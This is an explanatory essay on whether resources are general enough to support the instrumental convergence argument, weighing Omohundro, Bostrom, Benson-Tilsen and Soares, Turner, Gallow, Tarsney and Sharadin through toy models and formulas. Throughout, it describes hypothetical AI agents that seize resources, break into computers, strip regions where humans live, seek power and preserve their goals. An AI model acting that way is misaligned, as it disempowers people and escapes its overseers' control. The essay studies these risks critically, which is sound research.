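# How general and interchangeable resources are: matter, energy, compute, money, influence and time in the instrumental convergence argument

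## What the argument says, and what makes a resource general

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as proving theorems or winning at chess. An intermediate, or instrumental, goal is one the agent pursues because it helps with something else. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives the example of a donor who wants poor people to be better off. The donor would stop giving on learning that the money did no good, so giving was only an instrumental goal. Staying in existence is the standard example of an instrumental goal that very different agents share, and acquiring resources is another. The thesis matters most in the study of risks from artificial intelligence, where it supports the worry that a capable machine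 with a harmless-looking goal could compete with people for things they need.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Omohundro later explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has reason to acquire both, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason not to break into computers or rob banks to get them.

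Most later writers start from Nick Bostrom's wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom claims that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. The usefulness of resources depends on the agent's technology, which determines what it can do with a given amount of matter.

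In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's wording. The first is that certain things would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents will in fact pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks a much stronger argument is needed for the further claim that agents would pursue such things to a degree that disempowers humanity.

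How general resources are bears on the first of these claims, which is about usefulness. An agent may decline a useful resource for other reasons. But if each resource is useful for only a few goals, we can't infer from its usefulness that agents in general will pursue it.

### What counts as a resource

For this argument, a resource is broadly anything an agent can hold or use up that widens what it can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model roughly this idea mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their agent acts in a universe of separate regions. At each step it divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. Those actions may use up resources or yield new ones. More resources never hurt in this model, because they only add actions, and they have positive value whenever the agent's best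 plan includes an action it could not take without them.

The literature gives more concrete lists. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his March 2008 lecture, Omohundro names space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, unlike heat already at the temperature of its surroundings. The chess robot example adds money and compute, meaning chips, memory, network and the power to run them. AISafety.info adds influence and information.

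These eight resources are quite different from one another. Iron ore exists whether or not anyone agrees that it does. Compute is matter arranged in a very particular way, and it needs electricity to work. Money and influence are institutional resources, which exist because other people honour a claim, so a banknote would buy nothing on an uninhabited planet.

Information is the hardest of the eight resources to classify. Omohundro expects rational systems to acquire it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. In standard decision theory, free information never has negative value, because an agent can ignore it. But Bostrom points out that information has no value if it will never change a decision, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Different goals also require different facts. Tide tables, for example, help a harbour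 pilot but rarely a mathematician. Information as a category can therefore be useful for almost any goal even though nearly every particular piece of it is not. It is easy to overlook this distinction, for matter as well as for information.

### General, fungible, convertible

Three properties tend to run together in talk about resources, probably because money has all of them.

A resource is general if it is useful for a wide range of final goals. It is fungible if its units can replace one another without loss, as one dollar replaces another. It is convertible if its holder can turn it into another resource, by exchange or physical transformation, at some loss.

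A good memory is general but neither fungible nor convertible. It helps with nearly everything a person might try to do, but it does not come in identical units, and its owner can sell work that draws on it but not the memory itself. Prepaid washes on a launderette card in the customer's name are only fungible. Any wash is as good as any other, but they are useful only for laundry, and the launderette gives no refunds. A painting by a sought-after artist is only convertible. No other painting can replace it, and it does little for most people's plans unless it is sold, but its owner can sell it at auction for a great deal of money.

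The painting also shows why the distinction matters for the convergence argument. Its owner may want to fund a school or a war, and the painting will help with either, but only if the owner gives it up. A resource can therefore be useful for many goals either as it stands or through what its holder can get for it or make from it, in which case its usefulness is limited by how well it can be converted. Fungibility makes a resource easy to count, divide and trade, which often helps with conversion, but it doesn't by itself make the resource useful for more goals. The washes on the card are interchangeable, yet having more of them doesn't help a chess player.

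### Exchange and transformation

An agent can convert one resource into another by exchange or by transformation. In exchange, the agent trades with a partner who has what it wants and will accept what it offers. This usually also requires some institution to enforce the deal. In transformation, the agent turns one resource into another, as a refinery turns crude oil into petrol. This requires technology, and normally energy as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent technology as a resource that makes certain actions available, each of which replaces input resources with output resources.

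Theft changes who holds a resource but doesn't convert it into a different one. An agent that steals a steel mill, for example, gets only a steel mill. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others have, and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than taking by force or other means would.

An agent with no trading partners can therefore only use resources by transforming them, so what it holds is worth only what its own technology can make of it. It may have outlived its potential partners, be too far away from them, or find none willing to deal with it. This case matters in the literature because Bostrom pays special attention to a superintelligent "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals. He also allows for agents that cannot easily turn generic physical resources into anything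 they can use. For them, getting more may often not be worth the effort.

It helps to put this in a formula. Let *r* be a resource and *g* a goal. Write *k*(*r*, *s*) for the share of *r*'s value that survives when the agent converts it into *s*, and *u*(*s*, *g*) for how useful *s* is for the goal *g*, per dollar of what it cost, on a scale where 1 is the most useful thing there is. The worth of *r* for *g* is then the best the agent can do over all the things *r* can become:

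W(*r*, *g*) = the maximum, over all *s*, of *k*(*r*, *s*) × *u*(*s*, *g*)

One option is always to keep the resource as it is, which loses nothing, so *k*(*r*, *r*) = 1.

Here is an invented example. An automated theorem prover comes to own a steel mill that cost $100 million to build. The mill is useless for proving theorems, so *u* is 0 if the prover keeps it. Compute is what the prover needs, so *u* for compute is 1. A buyer offers 35% of what the mill cost, which is $35 million, and turning that money into working compute loses another 10%. The prover ends up with $31.5 million worth of compute:

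0.35 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.315

For this goal, the mill keeps 31.5% of its value. Because the losses multiply, a long chain of conversions loses a lot of value even when each step loses little. For example, four conversions that each keep 90% leave about 66%.

Without buyers, the prover has to make computers out of a steel mill with its own tools. If the best it can manage is $2 million worth, the mill's value for proving theorems drops from 31.5% to 2%, even though the mill and the goal haven't changed.

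By contrast, an agent that wants to make girders keeps the mill and gets the full value, 1. Both agents would rather have the mill than nothing, so in that sense it is useful to both. But if each could choose between the mill and $50 million worth of compute, the prover would take the compute, since $50 million is more than $31.5 million, and the girder maker would take the mill. Convertibility makes the mill useful for both goals, but not equally useful.

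The formula is a simplification because it treats twice as much of a resource as twice as useful and values each resource by itself, even though computers can't prove theorems without electricity. But it makes the disagreement easy to locate, because any claim that resources are general must be about *u*, *k*, or both.

### What hangs on the premise

Instrumental convergence is attractive because it would let us predict an agent's behavior from very little information. Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it was copied from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. If neither applies, we can ask which intermediate steps would help with almost any goal, and expect the agent to take them. Only this last method works when the agent's final goal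 is unknown, and it applies to resources only to the extent that they are general.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents an agent's options as a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and he represents ignorance of its goal by drawing its preferences at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If gaining a resource widens the set of lotteries in every direction, making the agent better at bringing about any outcome, the agent will choose to gain it with probability 1, even at some small risk of a bad outcome. If the resource adds some lotteries and removes none, but does not help in every direction, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, but not certain to.

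Two positions are hard to rank when each offers something the other lacks, as in most real choices. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict the random agent's choice in every case. For some pairs, the choice depends on what sort of preferences the agent is likely to have. For example, whether an agent takes the steel mill or the compute depends on whether it wants girders or theorems.

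Tarsney mentions money, energy and compute as "all-purpose" resources that might widen an agent's options in every direction. He adds that the assumption that they help with any end at all "involves quite a bit of idealization". The strength of the prediction depends on how idealized the assumption is. If a resource is useful for nearly everything, we can expect a capable agent to prefer more of it, other things equal, even if we know almost nothing else about the agent. If resources are useful only for certain goals, or only after a conversion that uses up other resources, we have to learn something about the agent's goals, technology and trading partners before predicting anything very specific.

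There are three main views on how general resources are. Omohundro and Bostrom hold that basic physical resources serve almost any goal, though Bostrom assumes "mature technology" that can turn them into nearly whatever an agent wants. Others hold that a resource's usefulness depends on the goal and on the choice the agent faces. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports this second view. It finds that agents with randomly selected desires lean toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving those desires, though Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. The third view starts from asset specificity, the economists' term for how much value an asset loses when it moves from its present use to the next best one. It holds that most of what agents own would lose much of its value in such a move, as a steel mill would and money would not.

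## The case that basic physical resources serve almost any goal

### From using resources well to acquiring more

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro argues that every computation and every piece of physical work requires space, time, matter and free energy, so having more of them helps with almost any goal. He describes rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". Expected utility is the value an agent puts on each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it thinks that outcome is. A wealth-seeking agent uses matter and energy to earn money and an altruistic one uses them to promote world peace, but both need the same resources.

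The fact that every action requires some matter and energy doesn't show that having more of them always helps. A game of chess requires a board, but a second board doesn't improve the game. The chess robot in Omohundro's 2013 essay can use more resources because its goal, to win as many games as possible against good players, has no upper limit. In his 2007 talk, he says the drives follow for an agent "if its goals are improved by having more resources". He adds that designers could try goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expects the pressure to acquire more to remain.

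What does most to fill the gap is his "resource balance principle", which is about using resources efficiently. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derives it from a small problem. Two programs share a fixed amount of storage, *S*, and each runs faster the more of it the program has, with diminishing gains. If the first program gets *s* and the second gets the rest, the total running time is *T*₁(*s*) + *T*₂(*S* − *s*). This total is lowest where a little more storage would save the same time in either program:

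*T*₁′(*s*) = *T*₂′(*S* − *s*)

Suppose that with *s* megabytes the first program takes 100/*s* seconds and the second takes 400/*s*, and that they share 30 megabytes. The best split gives 10 to the first and 20 to the second, for a total of 30 seconds. With this split, a little extra storage would save time at the same rate in both programs, one second per megabyte, so moving storage from one to the other gains nothing. An even split would take about 33 seconds.

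Omohundro applies the same reasoning to processors, memories, learning time, companies, and heart and lung size. In 2013 he wrote that he expected autonomous systems to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count towards expected utility.

The drive to acquire more follows from the same calculation. With a thirty-first megabyte, the two programs need about 29 seconds instead of 30. With 300 megabytes they need 3 seconds, and one more megabyte saves about a hundredth of a second. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so an agent that wants speed and gives up nothing to get storage would always take more.

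But the principle only works for a resource that can go to any of the competing uses, as storage can. The heart and lungs are a more awkward example because, although someone designing a body can give chest space to either organ, a surgeon can't turn spare lung into heart. An agent can use the principle to divide resources that are already general, at least among its own parts, but not to work out which resources are general.

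Omohundro also relies on the premise that resources are general earlier in the argument, when he explains why advanced systems would become rational. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving around the three cities. He calls this a vulnerability because it uses up time and energy with no benefit to the agent, and he argues that self-improving systems will find and remove such flaws. But the wasted time and energy are a loss only to an agent that has another use for them. If time and energy were useful for few goals, most agents would have little reason to make their preferences consistent.

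He also describes how an agent could deliberately make a resource less general. A weak system could scramble its free energy so that only it knows how to unscramble it, then destroy that knowledge if a stronger system attacks. The attacker would be unable to use the energy and would have done better to trade. So even on his account, the value of free energy to an agent can depend on what the agent knows.

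### What mature technology adds

Bostrom considers an objection drawn from human life. People usually gather far more than they need to survive, often to gain status, mates, friends and influence. A superintelligence without social rivals has nobody to impress, so it might seem to have no use for anything beyond the hardware that runs its mind and perhaps a virtual world.

Bostrom replies that this underrates what better technology can do with resources. Uranium ore was not much use to a medieval king. But at the late stage Bostrom calls mature technology, time, space, matter and free energy "could be processed to serve almost any goal". An agent could convert them into living things. It could run its own mind faster and for longer, simulate whole civilizations, or build backup systems and perimeter defences. He thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet's worth of resources.

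In the formula from the previous section, mature technology raises *k*, the share of value that survives conversion, but doesn't change *u*, the usefulness of each thing for a given goal. Gravel itself is still useless for proving theorems, but an agent that can turn it into processors with little loss has a use for it. On this view, basic resources are general mostly because of what an agent can make from them, so the agent's technology limits how general they are.

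Bostrom expects mature technology to include von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. An agent would need to build and launch only one successful probe, and its descendants could gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe, assuming that nobody else lives there. Acquiring resources would then take so little effort that even those of marginal value would be worth having.

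This means that Bostrom doesn't need conversion to be very efficient. If acquiring resources uses up few of them, the agent can come out ahead even when it converts only a tiny share of what it acquires. Suppose a probe takes one unit of resources and eventually brings in a billion. Even if the agent can use only a thousandth of one percent of what comes in, it gets back 10,000 units for the one it used.

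He then applies this to an agent that seems to need very little, a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways of using the resources at home, and to build stronger defences around them. Each addition would help less than the one before, but additions would also keep getting easier to make. Besides conversion, this step assumes that computation and security are useful for nearly any goal, so that an agent with no other use for a distant star can always turn it into one of those.

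In a footnote, Bostrom extends the point to an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. If it gives up nothing to get more resources and has nothing better to do, an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep acquiring them and checking. This is a useful answer to the second chessboard, because a goal can have a ceiling while the probability of having reached it keeps rising. But the argument depends on the agent valuing even tiny increases in that probability, so it doesn't apply to an agent that would stop once it was 99.9% sure.

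In another footnote, Bostrom argues that an agent won't necessarily stop expanding just because it cares less about the future the further away it is. Resources that arrive in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it now, but so are the resources it would spend on a probe launched shortly before then. Discounting shrinks both by the same proportion, apart from a constant factor. That factor could matter a good deal to a very impatient agent, since it has to spend resources on each probe before getting any back, and Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why an agent might not develop a technology.

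Bostrom adds that agents may do better not to seek more resources if they can't easily acquire or convert them, or if they have rivals of similar power. Others may already have claimed everything within a latecomer's reach. When an agent isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals, Bostrom thinks strategic considerations complicate its reasons for seeking resources in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

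This is a large concession, because no agent today has von Neumann probes or can turn arbitrary matter into whatever it likes. The argument from mature technology therefore doesn't directly cover any existing person, company or AI system. One can still argue that resources are general for them, but only from the conversions they can carry out.

### One more joule

A more demanding version of the claim comes from *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong. According to the article, even if we don't know whether a superintelligent agent wants to make paperclips or diamonds, we can still guess that its strategy will belong to the class "obtain more resources of matter, energy, and computation" rather than the class that obtains no more. The end products have little in common, since a diamond might contain no iron. But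 the best way to carry energy to a diamond plant is probably also a good way to carry it to a paperclip plant. Computation is slightly different from the other two resources, because an agent has to make it out of matter and energy. It is presumably on the list because so many plans would include making some.

To show that agents would generally acquire resources, one has to show that no plan without further acquisition does better, not just that acquiring resources is better than nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but the traveller has no reason to buy it when someone else sells one for $400. The claim is plausible for a strategy as broad as "acquire resources", but much less plausible for a narrow one like mining with pickaxes, because there are so many other ways to get ore.

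The article also argues that an agent will use every joule it can get if, for every plan it could follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. The 32-paperclip agent meets this condition if it can always use another joule for checking. An agent doesn't meet it if bounded effort can satisfy its goals and it counts side effects on the world against a plan. GreaterWrong treats such an agent as a special case that engineers would have to work to build, since most goals one could write down wouldn't have both properties.

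Even an agent with a use for every atom may care how the atoms are arranged, which limits how interchangeable resources are. For example, a paperclip maximizer wouldn't necessarily tear down a working paperclip factory for resources, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make, because the steel is worth more to the agent as a factory than as steel.

### A model with a common pool

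Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to formalize the argument mathematically. They were answering, among others, the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. They ask whether the agent would leave such a region alone.

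Whatever the agent gains in any region goes into one common pool, and at the next step the agent can allot anything in the pool to any region. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and yields something new along the way. If the agent doesn't have to put anything in, it is a "free lunch". The authors' example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and later pays it back. (Their formal definition is stricter than the example, since every single step has to give back what went into it.)

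Their Theorem 2 compares two situations. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get in all the other regions without any resources from the region it is indifferent to. Now suppose there is a cheap lunch in that region, and a plan for the other regions, such that:

1. the lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves free;
2. the lunch supplies the resources that the plan needs;
3. the plan achieves more than *u*.

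Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region the agent doesn't care about.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it cares about the 1s in each region.

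A very small example has two regions, A and H, of three bits each. The agent gets one point for each 1 in A and doesn't care about H, where we can imagine humans live. A starts as 000, H starts as 101, and the agent has no energy.

If the agent leaves H alone, it can burn one bit of A and use the energy to flip another, which gives X10 and one point. Burning the last 0 wouldn't help, because there would be nothing left to flip. So *u* = 1. If the agent burns all three bits of H instead, it has three units of energy and can turn A into 111, for three points. Burning takes no resources, the three units are exactly what the plan for A needs, and 3 is greater than 1. All three conditions hold, and every optimal strategy burns bits in H.

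Making the agent care a little about H doesn't help much. Suppose it gets half a point for each 1 in H, so that the state of H can change its score by at most 1.5 points. Theorem 3 extends the result to such an agent, provided that the plan beats *u* by more than H is worth to the agent. Since 3 is greater than 1 + 1.5, every optimal strategy still burns something in H.

Suppose we change one rule, so that energy from H can flip bits only in H. The agent can still carry this energy to A but can't use it there. The second condition fails, and the best possible result goes back to one point. The original agent, which doesn't care about H, now gains nothing by burning the bits there, although its goal and planning ability haven't changed.

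The model therefore assumes that resources are general. The common pool lets the agent move resources between regions without loss, and the second condition requires that what it gets in one region is what it needs in another. Both are true by stipulation in the Bit Universe, where there is only one kind of energy and it flips bits anywhere. The theorem then shows that an agent will take resources it can use when taking them causes no lasting loss. This is a useful reply to Tipler because it rules out the idea that indifference alone would protect a region, but it can't show that resources are useful for a wide range of goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are fairly open about this. They say that readers who already find Omohundro's arguments obvious will find the theorems trivial, and they call Theorem 3 a "partial confirmation" of Omohundro's thesis, on the condition that real actions produce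 a surplus of resources and that these make various other actions possible. Their evidence for this condition comes from the real world, in particular from how much energy the Earth's biosphere contains.

They can answer the objection about transferability because their model can treat technology as a resource that makes conversions possible. Suppose the agent in the changed universe has a converter that turns two units of H-energy into one unit that works in A. The agent burns the three bits of H, converts two of the three units, and flips one bit of A. It then burns a second bit of A to flip the third, and ends with two points. This is still more than one, so the agent again has reason to burn H. But if the converter needs four units of H-energy for each unit it produces, three bits aren't enough and the agent no longer has that reason.

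The reply works as a defence of the model, which can represent any rate of conversion, but it doesn't establish what the rate would be. Whether a real agent would strip a region it doesn't care about depends on how well it can convert the resources there, and Bostrom settles this by assuming mature technology.

### Options without resources

Another well-known result in this area doesn't involve resources at all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, where its actions determine the probability of each move. They define the power of a state *s* as

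POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function, which gives each state a reward, *V*\* is the most reward an agent can collect from *s* onwards, γ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Power is roughly how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The difference comes from having a choice, so what the agent owns matters only if it opens up further states. A crate of gold that the agent can neither spend nor use adds no power. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries,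 most reward functions favour keeping options open. They conjecture in their discussion that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources.

### What would settle it

For agents with mature technology, it would help most to know how efficiently physics allows them to turn arbitrary matter and free energy into arbitrary structures. Large losses in conversion might not do much damage to Bostrom's argument, since acquiring more resources could take very little effort. It would do more damage to find a large class of goals that depend on things no agent could manufacture and that extra computation and security wouldn't help achieve. For agents without such technology, one would have to measure the conversions open to them now, by taking something an agent could realistically acquire and asking how much of what it needs it could get in return, and whether that is more than it used up.

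## The case that usefulness depends on the goal

### Candles and milk

Omohundro and Bostrom start from what an agent could do with resources. Several philosophers have replied that we can conclude little from this until we know what the agent wants and what it would have to give up.

Gallow argues that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, more power is always worth having, but only because of how we defined it. In the same sense, he writes, birthday candles are worth having as long as they have no drawbacks. That doesn't show that advanced machines will stockpile candles. The definition also makes power relative to ends, so we can't tell what would make an agent powerful without knowing its goal.

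Acquiring resources usually means giving something up. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing better technology would only delay the delivery. He also says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his own ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

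One answer is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply works well for the milk example, where the agent minds every minute of delay, but less well against Bostrom's self-copying probes, which bring in far more matter and energy than they use. An agent would have to mind the waiting, or the launch itself, for such a probe not to be worthwhile.

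### Drawing desires at random

The milk errand is only one goal, and the convergence thesis allows for exceptions. To find out what agents would do in general, Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that gives a number to every possible world, meaning every complete way things could turn out. He then draws the numbers at random, under three conditions:

1. We expect the agent to like every world equally.
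2. Its liking for a world is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as below it.
3. Learning how much it likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different consequences. If it is choosing only between a plan that gathers resources and a plan that doesn't, we should expect it to be as likely to choose one as the other.

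With three or more acts, the agent can be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow adds the assumption that the numbers all come from the same normal distribution, and shows that the agent then leans towards acts that leave less to chance. For an act that leads to various worlds with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, our uncertainty about how much the agent will like the act is proportional to

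√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes. The formula gives 1 for the certain act and about 0.71 for each of the others. An average of two random numbers tends to fall near the middle, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. The agent chooses it about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32% of the time.

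Gallow finds two more biases, one of them towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it will drink tea or coffee, and it can change its desires so that it will later choose tea. If it now prefers coffee, it loses by changing them, and if it now prefers tea, it gains nothing. Gallow shows that the bias remains when the agent may also care about the change itself. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

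The other bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. For example, in a game with ten prizes, an agent can each day take that day's prize and stop, or wait for the next. Only one of the ten possible plans takes the first prize, so an agent with random desires waits on the first day 90% of the time.

Resources often open up choices, so this looks like a reason to gather them, but Gallow warns that more choices don't always mean more resources or more safety. In another of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Since playing leads to more choices, the random agent will probably play, although it has a one in six chance of dying each time. Gallow also sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance, and new technology may even make the future harder to predict.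 He therefore finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, though there may be one in particular decisions.

### One plan against many

A commenter on Gallow's draft on GreaterWrong objected that none of his examples include an action that works like acquiring resources. The commenter suggested a world described by a thousand numbers, where an agent has a million steps to edit them. The agent could spend an early step improving its technology, so that each later edit has a larger effect. The commenter expected most agents with random goals to do this.

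Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. More plans include the early improvement if it opens up more choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The reader then sharpened the objection by pointing out that Gallow's coin-toss result compares one complete plan with another, while the question is whether the best plan is likely to contain the improvement. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets, any two tickets have the same chance of winning, but someone who holds 900 of them will probably win. The reader added that both of the biases Gallow describes disappear if the world is fully predictable and the improvement leaves the number of available actions unchanged. Gallow did not reply to this version in the thread.

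I think the reader is right about the difference between the two questions, but the second version needs another assumption. If as many plans include the improvement as leave it out, drawing a plan at random no longer favours it. Whether the improvement helps then depends on how the agent's values for different worlds are related.

In a small example, an agent controls a single number, which starts at 0. Without the improvement it can finish at −1, 0 or 1. With the improvement it can finish at −10, 0 or 10. Either way, three histories are possible. If we draw the values of all six histories independently from the same distribution, the best history is as likely to be one with the improvement as one without it.

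If the agent cares only about the final number and values nearby numbers almost alike, then −1, 0 and 1 are worth about the same to it, while −10 and 10 might be much better or much worse. If the values of −10, 0 and 10 are unrelated, there is a two in three chance that −10 or 10 is the best of them. If 0 is the best, the agent can stay there and lose almost nothing. For most agents of this kind, the improvement is worth having.

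Another commenter objected to Gallow's third condition for the same reason, arguing that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. This seems right for most goals we can describe. An agent that wants paperclips will presumably like a world with 1,001 of them about as much as a world with 1,000. So Gallow found no bias towards resources largely because of an unrealistic assumption about desires. But dropping that assumption still doesn't let us predict a bias when we know nothing about the agent's desires, because we have to say which worlds the agent will treat as similar.

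### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney also draws preferences at random, but he assumes less about how they are distributed. He rules out only complete indifference between outcomes, and he doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. His agents care only about final outcomes, so an agent that gains a resource and never uses it can end up just as well off as if it had never gained it. In Gallow's model, an agent might dislike merely having the resource. This difference explains much of why Tarsney's results support convergence more than Gallow's do.

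Tarsney's random agent is more likely to choose a position that adds options and removes none. But a position can also offer more options than another without containing the other's options. In Tarsney's example, one path leads to a single lottery and the other to a choice of two, yet a random agent is equally likely to take either. The additional lottery only helps agents that would have taken the second path anyway. Similarly, a second furnace makes a steel mill more useful to girder makers without making it useful for more goals.

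His proof that no ranking of positions can predict every such choice uses a decision tree with two branches. With three possible outcomes, the agent can rule out one outcome on the first branch, leaving an even chance of each of the others. On the second branch, it can favour one outcome, giving it a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

Suppose an agent is easy to please, so that two outcomes are worth 1 to it and the third is worth 0. If it rules out the bad outcome, it is certain to get 1. If it favours one of the good outcomes, it can expect only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it rules out the bad one. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0, can expect 1/2 from ruling out a bad outcome and 3/5 from favouring the good one, so it favours the good one.

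An agent between these extremes values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at *m*. Ruling out the worst is then worth (1 + *m*)/2, and favouring the best is worth 3/5 + *m*/5. These are equal when *m* is 1/3, so agents with a higher *m* do better by ruling out the worst, and agents with a lower *m* do better by favouring the best. Neither branch gives more power to agents in general. It may be just as hard to rank a resource that works like insurance against one that works like venture capital.

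The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. We can see why by adding two more options to the example. The first lets the agent give any outcome a 95% probability, with the remaining 5% split equally between the other two outcomes, and the second lets it choose the outcome.

| Option | Easy to please | Hard to please |
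|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.5 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bring about any outcome with 95% probability | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| Bring about any outcome with certainty | 1 | 1 |

No option beats absolute power for either agent. Near-absolute power is almost as good, and an agent would prefer to rule out the worst outcome only if *m* were above about 0.95.

Even so, the two agents would accept very different risks for absolute power. If failure meant the worst outcome, the hard-to-please agent would gamble on absolute power whenever its chance of success was above 60%. The easy-to-please agent wouldn't accept any risk, because it is already certain of a good outcome. Tarsney says that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative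 about agents in a world with many rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

### More than what?

Bostrom's claim that resources help with almost any goal could mean that having a great many resources helps more than having none, or that it helps more than having a moderate amount. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that only the first claim is plausible.

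Sharadin reaches this conclusion by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but that requires something to compare it with. We can't always compare it with doing nothing, because sometimes doing nothing is the best option. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the post unless he does anything further, such as writing to ask about it. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to say that taking an action *rather than* some particular alternative promotes a goal.

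Sharadin agrees that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none. But that would only be worrying if agents often had to choose between extreme resources and none, and we could prevent this by making moderate resources easy to get. The danger comes from the further claim that extreme resources promote goals better than moderate ones, which Sharadin thinks is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now has no better chance with a million dollars than with one dollar, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming extremely wealthy.

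Bostrom could reply that extra money still helps get the gum. His agent with 32 paperclips keeps using resources to check its work, and someone with a million dollars could likewise send a second buyer in case the first has an accident. This might raise the chance of getting the gum from 99.9% to 99.99%. Sharadin can answer that he wants the gum now and has no time to arrange a second buyer. But the example is much weaker if the person who wants gum has a month to get it and cares about nothing else. Being middle class is a better counterexample because extreme wealth is incompatible with that goal no matter how much time the agent has.

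Thorstad similarly questions whether agents would pursue something useful to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, even if many of them pursue it to some degree. Most people want to be paid, but hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Evidence that agents want some money or power therefore doesn't show that they want enough of it to disempower humanity.

The usual reply is that a badly designed agent might lack the concerns that restrain people. Thorstad points out that an imperfect design need not be dangerous in this way. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, but that alone gives it no reason to take over the world. To have such a reason, it would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that the gain could outweigh the harm.

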